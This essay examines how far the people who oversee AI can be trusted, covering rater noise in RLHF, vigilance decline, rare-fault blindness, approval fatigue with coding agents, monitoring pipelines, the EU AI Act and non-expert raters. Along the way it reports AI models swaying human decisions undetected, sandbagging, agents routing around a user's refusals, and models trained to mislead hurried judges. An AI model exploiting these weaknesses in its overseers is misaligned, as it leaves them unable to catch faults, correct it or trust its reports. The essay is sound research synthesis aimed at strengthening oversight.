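# Can the People Who Oversee AI Be Trusted? Fatigue, Cheating, Insider Threats and Capture

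## Where people oversee AI and what is assumed about them

Human oversight of AI is the practice of having people watch, test and correct AI systems to limit the harm those systems do. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe it as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor how a system runs and what it outputs, and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law call for it. Their definition concerns systems already in use, but companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, depend on human judgement from training onwards. In this wider sense, an overseer is anyone whose judgement should catch or correct faults in an AI system at any stage.

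Several kinds of people oversee a typical AI model. Raters, usually contractors, compare its answers. Red-teamers attack it to find faults before the public does. Monitors read alerts about its behaviour, approvers decide whether to release it, and evaluators from outside the company test it or audit the company's own tests. Each check works only if the person doing it is competent, pays attention and wants to get the answer right.

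### One model, from training to release

The first form of oversight is rating, and *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the task clearly. Its annotators, who all had at least a bachelor's degree in a STEM field, saw a prompt, a reference answer and two responses labelled A and B, with model names and automatic scores hidden. They could choose A, B or a tie, or say that both answers were bad or that they could not judge. They judged correctness first, and considered length, fluency and politeness only when the answers were otherwise equal. The reference answer made this research audit easier than some rating work, such as comparing two pieces of advice to a grieving user, where no reference answer exists.

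For each comparison, the rater produces a record of the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. A collection of these records is called preference data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that the raters' labels are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are. Raters work under instructions, within a culture and under time pressure, and they may prefer a wrong answer because it sounds confident.

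Red-teamers receive access to the model, sometimes in a form the public never sees. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outside organisations working on cybersecurity and biosafety tested models both with and without their safeguards. Several others could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which helped them look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. Red-teamers produce a list of attacks that worked. If the list is short, the model may be robust or the tester may have given up early, and the developer cannot tell which from the list alone. The developer also relies on testers to hand over everything they find, although a working attack has value to other people.

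Once staff begin to use the model, somebody has to monitor it. Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (March 2026) describes a system in which one AI model reads the finished sessions of OpenAI's internal coding agents, including their reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to people. A newsletter account, *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, adds that the system assigns each session a severity level within 30 minutes and alerts the company's safety oversight and security incident teams. Reviewers therefore see only a small, pre-sorted share of the activity and decide whether each case is an incident or a false alarm. Cost is the reason for the sorting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says human oversight will remain expensive, so developers delegate much of it to cheaper AI judges,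 which will typically be weaker than the systems they check.

Developers have sometimes assumed that the people who oversee AI are reliable. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, which held that its models were unable to scheme against their developers. It assumed that AI systems working inside the company would face oversight at least as strong as human employees do. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that this baseline is "asserted, not demonstrated", and cites DeepMind's own tests, in which models swayed human decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection.

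Someone must decide whether to release an AI system. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists what may inform the risk assessment: test results, outside research, consultations with internal and external experts, and incident investigations. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group uses such material to make a recommendation on safeguards, company leaders approve or reject it, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The final word therefore lies with people who are also responsible for the company's products and revenue, and the arrangement assumes that they can set this aside. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks OpenAI to remove the leaders' ability to override the group.

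Outside evaluators may work before or after that decision. Some run their own tests. Others do what OpenAI calls methodology review, which means reading the company's evidence and commenting on whether it supports the conclusion. Anyone who reads the evaluators' report has to assume that they would have published bad news about the company that gave them access.

### How ratings become training

Raters influence the model more directly than any of these other overseers, and the mathematics of training shows exactly where an assumption about them enters. Training from human preferences, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps. First, raters compare pairs of answers. Second, a separate model, called the reward model, learns from their choices to score any answer. Third, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers earn high scores, which can be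 done without raters present.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons. Let $r(x,y)$ be the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

Only the difference $d$ between the scores matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a reward model is a proxy built from comparisons, with an arbitrary zero for each prompt, and cannot serve as an absolute measure. The formula predicts an even split if the scores are equal, 73 per cent of choices going to the higher-scoring answer if the gap is 1, and 88 per cent if it is 2. Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}}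 - r_{\text{rejected}})$.

A wrong label on an easy pair affects a reward model more than a correct one. Suppose the model already scores answer A ahead of answer B by 2. A new label for A widens that gap with a strength of 0.12, while a label for B narrows it with a strength of 0.88, about seven times as much.

If many raters judge the same pair and 30 per cent of them toss a coin, A's share of the choices falls from 88 to 77 per cent and the fitted gap shrinks from 2 to about 1.2, but A still ranks above B. If some raters instead always choose B, whatever their reason, the order flips once they make up about 43 per cent of the pool. For a closer pair, with a true gap of 0.5, about 20 per cent is enough. Random carelessness therefore weakens the preferences the reward model learns, while a shared error can reverse them, most easily when the pair is close.

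The formula has no term for a rater who did not read the answers. When choices split, it treats the two answers as close in quality, whatever the cause. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that practice often violates the usual assumptions, including that preferences form a consistent order and that choices are independent, with "no annotator effects". People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, for example, when a different quality catches their eye each time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that when raters differ in their preferences, pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the mix of preferences, and rankings of three or more answers are needed. A company that keeps only pairwise choices will therefore struggle to tell what kinds of rater it has hired.

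In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question the underlying assumption that each label expresses a preference the rater really holds. They draw on survey research, including the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people's answers to the same political questions at different times barely correlated on several issues. Many respondents had no opinion and supplied one, known as a non-attitude, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. In experiments on two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

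Those figures show that verdicts depend on which raters stay in the pool, but not whether the filtered verdicts are truer. Ghafouri and colleagues also concede that raters probably do have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better, and that a person who picks A in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference that is fit for training. The problem is with questions about harm, politics or emotional support, which matter most for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values.

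Errors at this stage can also lead to more errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how a tired overseer approves whatever reads fluently, training rewards the system for winning approval, and the system drifts towards output that tired people approve.

### A judge between two AIs

Some researchers hope to ease the burden on the human by making AI systems check each other. *AI safety via debate* (2018) introduced debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, who names the winner. The judge need not know the subject, since each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors. Debate depends on a hypothesis, stated in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), that with ideal debaters a lie is easier to refute than the truth, so the best strategy is never to lie.

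The reward still depends on the judge. The 2018 proposal tells judges to punish a debater whose opponent has exposed a misleading statement, but acknowledges that they may not. For example, if Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe the convincing one. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) states that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

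*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) sketches how to model an imperfect judge. An ideal judge starts with accurate beliefs about how likely each state of the world is, updates them on the evidence the debaters reveal, and settles on the expected answer. If the starting beliefs are skewed, the debaters' payoffs change, so a debater who wants to win should tailor its arguments to those beliefs. The paper also raises the possibility that debaters find a "bug" in the human judge, or turn to bribery or coercion. Although debate spares the judge from having to find the flaw in an argument, it doesn't prevent a dishonest judge from declaring the wrong side the winner.

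### Four ways for an overseer to fail

A rater with no opinion, an overruled adviser and a bribed judge are all bad overseers, for different reasons. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) offer a way to sort these failures. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and identify four conditions a person must meet to do that.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | What happens without it |
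|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system ("epistemic access") | Enough understanding of the situation to see the risk and know a remedy | Ignorance: a rater cannot tell a sound proof from a faulty one |
| Power to intervene ("causal power") | An available action that really changes the system or its effects | Powerlessness: the stop button does nothing, or leaders overrule the objection |
| Control over one's own conduct ("self-control") | The ability to choose an action and carry it through | Fatigue or coercion: the mind wanders, or someone else dictates the decision |
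| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce risk, with due regard for other people's interests | Bad intentions: the overseer does not care, has a rival interest or wants harm |

The first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, so Sterz and colleagues summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A saboteur who understands the system, can stop it and acts freely is fully to blame for what follows, but is useless as an overseer. Better tools, more authority and more rest therefore strengthen a saboteur as much as a well-meaning overseer.

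Sterz and colleagues wrote mainly about people who supervise systems in use, but consider their definition broad enough to cover many roles along the AI pipeline. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much a given job requires. They deliberately omit competence from their list of conditions because they see it as something that helps a person meet them.

Real cases do not always fall into one row. Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion as weakening knowledge, self-control and intentions. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), written partly by staff of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, places malicious hires under intentions. It places threats against overseers under self-control, because a threatened overseer carries out somebody else's decision. Bribery seems to belong under intentions too, because an overseer who takes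 a bribe still chooses. Accountability can help or harm oversight. Having to explain their decisions may make overseers more attentive, but they may stop overriding the AI if they must file a report each time.

Good intentions are the hardest of the four to secure through design. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and research on work, acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests or ill will from overseeing badly. It suggests that satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

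### Before the decision or after it

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, also distinguishes overseers by whether they can influence the first decision. First-degree overseers can, such as a doctor who weighs an AI's diagnosis or a content moderator whose decision removes a post. Second-degree overseers can only correct decisions afterwards, as auditors do, or as Meta's Oversight Board does when it restores a post that the company took down.

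At AI companies, release approvers are first-degree overseers under this distinction. Staff who read alerts about finished agent sessions are second-degree overseers, because the agent has already acted. Raters are harder to place because they shape every later answer without seeing any of them. Laux finds the same difficulty with developers who set a system's thresholds, and would decide case by case whether to count them as overseers.

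Both groups may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. Each problem can arise at either degree, which gives four areas of concern with different remedies. For example, a doctor who works with a medical AI needs medical knowledge, while an auditor of the same system may have more use for statistics. Laux suspects that untrained reviewers are especially likely to choose an AI's prediction over a colleague's. He also warns that auditors who hope for repeat business may start to favour the interests of the firms they audit, which is known as capture.

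Laux treats tiredness and boredom as problems of incentives, while Sterz and colleagues discuss them mainly as problems of self-control. This matters in practice because a manager who sees fatigue as an incentive problem will use pay and penalties, while one who sees it as lost self-control will shorten the shift. As a remedy, Laux proposes six institutional design principles that start from distrust of the overseer.

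### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the best-known attempt to write human oversight into law. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those for remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, after that month's amendments to the Act, and marks no change to this article. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be in a position, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

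- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law may waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Under a related rule on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use such a system, called deployers, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

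Neither article specifies which qualifications count as competence or how much oversight is effective. Both cover overseers' knowledge and power fairly fully but contain almost nothing about their intentions. Sterz and colleagues found little that directly addresses intentions in the Act, which regulates actions rather than motives, although its penalties give people a reason to comply. Two-person confirmation could guard against a corrupt overseer, and Laux suggests reading it that way, but the drafters didn't explain why they included it. Article 14 also applies only to systems in use, so it doesn't cover contractors who rate answers during training or executives who sign off releases.

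These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them from 2 August 2026, partly because technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The regulation also weakened a general duty on AI literacy, so companies must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it. Some guidance is already available, including the *Human Oversight Guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

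### Is the problem neglected?

Several researchers believe their field has neglected the people who oversee AI. Ditz and colleagues say that debate has centred on whether oversight works and has overlooked whether it is secure. They argue that systematic threat modelling, the standard method for listing how an attacker might break a system, exists for AI systems but had been missing for the people who oversee them. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar complaint about raters. They say the field has invested heavily in better reward models and better ways to combine labels, but has given less systematic attention to whether the labels contain preferences at all.

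Others see less that is new in overseeing AI. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, records a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. There, Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg reviewed research on people working with imperfect automation and concluded that many of the "new" problems were "not so new at all". Gaube and colleagues write that the conditions for effective oversight of AI "are yet to be understood". They also cite decades of studies from aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, but they think the scale and opacity of current AI change the task.

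It is too strong to say that the problem of unreliable overseers has been neglected. Even the papers that complain of neglect draw on older research. Ghafouri and colleagues take their central idea from sixty years of behavioural science, and Ditz and colleagues cite existing security research on coercion, bribery and disgruntled employees. Dishonest overseers had also appeared in AI research before either paper, in the 2019 work on debate and in Sterz and colleagues' account of ill intent. There is better support for the narrower complaint that other fields know a great deal about tired, careless and corrupt inspectors, but AI developers have been slow to apply this knowledge to the people who rate, test and approve their models.

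## Fatigue and lapses of attention

An honest overseer who knows the subject can still let a fault through because their attention has lapsed. Psychologists describe several ways this happens. People notice less the longer they watch, they miss rare faults more often than common ones, and they stop reading warnings that have always turned out to be harmless. These problems need different remedies. For example, rest helps a tired observer, but it doesn't solve the problem of missing faults because they are rare.

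### Watching for a long time

Research on declining attention began in 1943, when the British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, 2025). Mackworth built a laboratory version of the task, the Clock Test. According to Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, participants watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white surface, one equal step every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and they had to report the skip. Some watched for an hour, some for two hours, and others for two half-hours with a 30-minute break between them.

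After the first half-hour, participants missed more skips, and performance stayed low for the rest of the session. Those who took the break recovered fully. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter written with tank crews in mind, puts the decline at about 10 per cent after 30 minutes, with a slower decline after that, though Shalev calls it drastic. In many later experiments, at least half of the eventual loss came within the first 15 minutes.

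Psychologists still disagree about what declines when people keep watch for a long time. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the dispute to the early 1960s. Observers may get worse at telling a signal from the background, grow reluctant to report a doubtful one, or stop looking for a while. A reviewer who has grown reluctant may need different instructions, while one who has stopped looking needs a break.

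It is also unclear how far results from watching a clock pointer apply to reviewing AI output. The review chapter describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours. Their performance declined little or not at all, although they missed some signals throughout. Other researchers found that extra mental demand helps only up to a fairly low level, after which the decline returns. Comparing two essays or reading code is demanding work, so Mackworth's half-hour is a poor guide to when a reviewer's attention will decline. His successors found that when items arrive faster, people detect fewer signals and their performance falls more steeply, and this probably applies more widely.

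### Faults that hardly ever occur

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people search artificial baggage images for targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that searchers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did.

People do worse with still rarer targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 per cent of targets that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Professional training does not prevent this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found the same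 weakness in radiologists and airport screeners.

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 AI outputs a day, of which ten (1 per cent) are faulty. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of the faults misses one, and a reviewer who catches 70 per cent, as Wolfe's searchers did when targets were equally rare, misses three. If neither rejects any good outputs, their daily accuracy is 99.9 and 99.7 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for someone who approves everything unread.

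Even a manager who knew where all ten faults were could not reliably tell from one day's work which reviewer was better. By chance alone, the better reviewer would miss three or more faults on about 7 per cent of days, and the worse one would miss at most one fault on about 15 per cent of days.

Signal detection theory, the standard model of such tasks, helps explain why rarity matters. It separates a reviewer's ability to tell good items from faulty ones from their readiness to report a fault. Each item arouses some degree of suspicion, and the reviewer reports it if the suspicion passes a threshold. Let $d'$ be the gap between the average suspicion that faulty and good items arouse, in standard deviations, and let $p$ be the share of items that are faulty. A reviewer who wants to make as few errors as possible, and who counts a missed fault and a false alarm as equally bad, should set the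 threshold at

$$t = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

standard deviations above the average for good items. Take a reviewer with a $d'$ of 3. If half the items are faulty, the best threshold is 1.5 and the reviewer misses 7 per cent of faults. If 1 per cent are faulty, the best threshold is about 3, and the same reviewer misses 51 per cent, while being right about more than 99 per cent of all items. A company that judges its reviewers by overall accuracy therefore encourages them to let rare faults through.

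Wolfe's searchers did not go that far, and other explanations may account for part of the effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who nearly always press the "nothing here" button can start to press it too soon. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes tests with road hazards and blood cells. In these tests, rarity made people more reluctant to report a target only when they learned whether their answers were right. Reviewers who never find out what they missed may therefore be less affected.

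As AI systems improve, their faults become rarer. Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people grow complacent. The rare-target effect also suggests that people will miss a larger share of the remaining faults, though the total number missed can still fall. At Wolfe's rates, a reviewer of 1,000 items would miss 35 faults if half the items were faulty, and three if 1 per cent were.

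### Approving without reading

People who use AI coding agents receive a steady stream of permission requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 per cent.

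An approval rate alone cannot show whether people are paying attention. If one request in a hundred were dangerous, a user who judged every request correctly would approve 99 per cent of them. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably safe, but points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes. This shows that people read plans, but it is weaker evidence of attention to commands, because a user may reject a safe plan simply to have the work done differently.

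Anthropic also ran an experiment that measured attention directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command came early in the session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests.

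Repetition seems to have made people less careful, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, since more than 80 per cent of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. The early and late figures also come from different people, because each tester saw only one such command. Anthropic had a stake in the outcome, as it was about to replace manual approval with an automated check as the default. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers may take more care over their own projects.

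Anthropic's records of real use suggest the same thing, though less clearly. Among sessions that its safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. At some point, 62 per cent of them had also avoided approval requests by bypassing permissions or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer.

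Developers who check an agent's code carefully do not always check its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Code review can miss the resulting harm, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not, so knowing about the danger evidently doesn't make people read the requests carefully.

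Some people interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) deliberately checked less when the stakes were low, time was short or they trusted the AI, while others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped checking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than growing trust. Refusing can also be tiring. One interviewee turned down several requests, but the agent tried another route, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit they had tried to set.

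Even an alert user may not be able to judge an agent's request for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 cases, the request showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves any code in that script.

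A longer record comes from code review, where a person checks proposed changes before a project accepts them. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers over seven months. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. The rest contained only comments. Reviewers also wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on specific lines in their last tenth of reviews than in their first.

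Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because comments fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most. That is weak evidence, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to write. Approvals of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers had become more lenient towards AI code in particular, not simply tired or lenient in general. They may have stopped checking it, or learned that it was usually good. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents improved.

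### The working day of a rater

Raters often have less control over their pace than software developers do. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, combines a survey of 160 data workers in the United States with 15 interviews. Its figures are self-reported. AWU-CWA is also a party to the dispute over these conditions, since it is a union that represents workers at Google's parent company and its contractors.

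Many raters receive an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those who did felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. About 87 per cent said they regularly received tasks they lacked adequate training for. Workers also complained that the criteria for evaluating their work were unclear. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, but only 30 per cent were paid for that time.

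Raters view some harmful material so that the public does not have to. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that raters have little or no access to mental health benefits, and that only 23 per cent have health insurance through their employer. The two groups argue that poor conditions lead to riskier AI systems. Their survey could not test this because it did not measure the quality of ratings, but the research on pace makes their argument about time limits plausible.

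Oversight can be dull even when the workload is light. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) spent three months studying eight university tutors who oversaw an AI assistant used by 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week, alongside teaching and marking. The tutors found the work repetitive, could not see whether their feedback changed anything, and missed contact with the students.

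In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases, or on the kinds of answer the AI was likely to mark wrongly.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

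Breaks have the longest record as a remedy. Participants recovered fully after the half-hour rest in Mackworth's experiment, and Klein and Feltmate describe another experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in detection. Feedback on performance also helped. Urging people to be especially attentive did not, nor did Mackworth's warning to some participants that an aircraft would soon enter a danger zone. In another of his tests, performance improved sharply after a telephone message encouraged people to try harder, but Klein and Feltmate attribute this to the interruption.

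There is less evidence that lighter workloads and rotation help. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes moving people between tasks and dropping output targets. The proposals are sensible, but neither paper tested them.

Faas and colleagues tried to improve the interface with six changes, two of which worked well. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the task more stimulating, and a way to share cases with one another gave them a sense of community. The tutors were still unsure whether their work mattered. Faas and colleagues think this is a fault in the oversight arrangement that no interface can fix. The study was about how the tutors experienced the work, so it does not show whether they caught more of the AI's mistakes.

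To counter the rare-target effect, researchers have mostly tried to make targets seem more common. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only inserting short bursts in which targets were common and searchers received feedback helped people find rare targets, and it also led to more false alarms. Other researchers have exaggerated the number of targets people had missed. According to Caruso and colleagues, this made people more willing to report a target, and too willing in a simulated breast-screening task.

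Becker and colleagues scattered planted targets throughout the task. In one experiment, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. The planted targets raised detection of the real ones from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent, with no significant increase in false alarms. Airports already use a similar system that projects images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. In AI work, planted faults known as sentinel tasks can also help employers reward raters who really check.

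Planted faults may keep reviewers of AI alert to known problems without helping them find a fault that nobody has thought of. In another of the experiments, detection did not improve at all for a target that never appeared among the planted ones. Planting also does not always beat simpler methods. In the experiment reported in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting planted cases worked no better than having two people screen each image.

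An automated check can also handle most items and pass only the suspicious ones to people, as OpenAI does when it monitors its coding agents. Anthropic's check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. In an earlier test on the work of Anthropic's staff, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped.

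If a check with those earlier error rates screened the 1,000 items in the example above, it would send about 12 to the reviewer, eight of them faulty. Faults would no longer be rare among the items the reviewer saw, and the reviewer would have time to read every one. But nearly two of the ten faults would never reach a person, which is better than a reviewer who misses three but worse than one who misses one. Anthropic similarly concedes that, for users who carefully check every action themselves, switching to its automated check is "arguably a regression".

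## Overseers who cannot judge what they are shown

An alert, honest reviewer who reads every word can still approve a wrong answer because they cannot tell that it is wrong. Rest and better pay do little to help, since this reviewer lacks knowledge. Sometimes an employer has assigned work outside the reviewer's field. The AI system may have learned to make its mistakes convincing, or the reviewer may have lost a skill by leaving the work to a machine.

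### Raters outside their field

Google pays outside firms, including GlobalLogic, to rate the answers of its chatbot Gemini. In December 2024 the news site TechCrunch reported a change in the instructions for GlobalLogic's raters, and Android Authority reproduced the wording. Raters had previously been told to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" for it. They were now told to "not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge" and to rate the parts they understood.

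In Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* (2024), Google replied that ratings do not directly affect its algorithms, but in aggregate help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that raters can give useful feedback without knowing the subject, for example on formatting.

This is partly right, since a layperson can see that an answer is confusing or ignores half the question. But many laypeople may prefer the same neat but wrong answer. Unlike random carelessness, a shared error can put the wrong answer first, and collecting more ratings from the same pool only makes that result look more certain. Real ratings seem to contain such errors, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in two datasets was systematic and biased in direction. If Google uses the ratings only for measurement, such errors would mislead the company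 about Gemini's quality without directly teaching Gemini anything false.

It is unclear whether the 2024 instruction still applies. Later reports about Google's raters focus on working conditions. Guardian reporting quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* describes a GlobalLogic rater who came to doubt the quality of her work as the constraints on it tightened. *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours* (Bitter, 2026) reports that people now also train AI for Google through Uber. Four of them said it paid more per hour than their earlier AI training jobs, though workers also complained of chaotic scheduling. Higher pay may attract more specialists, but someone still has to match each task to a person who understands it.

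### When the experts are wrong

Even specialists make mistakes when they judge advanced work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, collected from experts who had already solved them. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialties much longer. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the collection. A company would therefore need a large panel of people to check a model's work across this one discipline.

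The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web search and coding tools, reached the right final answer on 49 of the 50 problems. Several of these answers initially seemed wrong because they differed from the experts' solutions. The team rechecked those problems with the experts and found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answer proved right in every case.

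The experts chose these problems themselves, in their own specialties, and did not face the three-minute time limit that some raters do. Chandra and colleagues give no exact count of the faulty solutions, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. Some contributors also used AI tools on their solutions, so the mistakes may not all have been human.

The mistakes came to light only because Astra and the expert disagreed. If Astra had made the same errors, nobody would have had a reason to recheck the solutions. Training on the uncorrected solutions would have penalised the model for correct answers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert re-grading also revealed broken evaluations in leading physics benchmarks.

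Stronger models also make mistakes that are harder to spot. Some errors by the weaker agents in *TheoPhysEval* would have been obvious to an expert. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 applied formulas for five dimensions unchanged to a four-dimensional problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems, and its errors were subtler. In one case it used starting data from a relevant paper instead of the data specified in the question. So a reviewer who catches all of a weak model's mistakes may still miss those of a strong one.

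Each of these physics problems had a definite answer, which made checking easier. In the computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, agents sometimes appeared to complete a task, but closer review showed they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. To catch this, a reviewer has to understand how the work should be done, as well as what a plausible result looks like.

### Mistakes that persuade

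A model trained on human approval can raise its score by being right more often or just by seeming right more often. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether standard training would make models more convincing without making them more accurate.

In the first task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The researchers hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork and gave them the passage and three minutes to decide which option was correct. Most of these judges described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read, so the judges could only skim them. In the second task, ten computer science and electronic engineering students had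 ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

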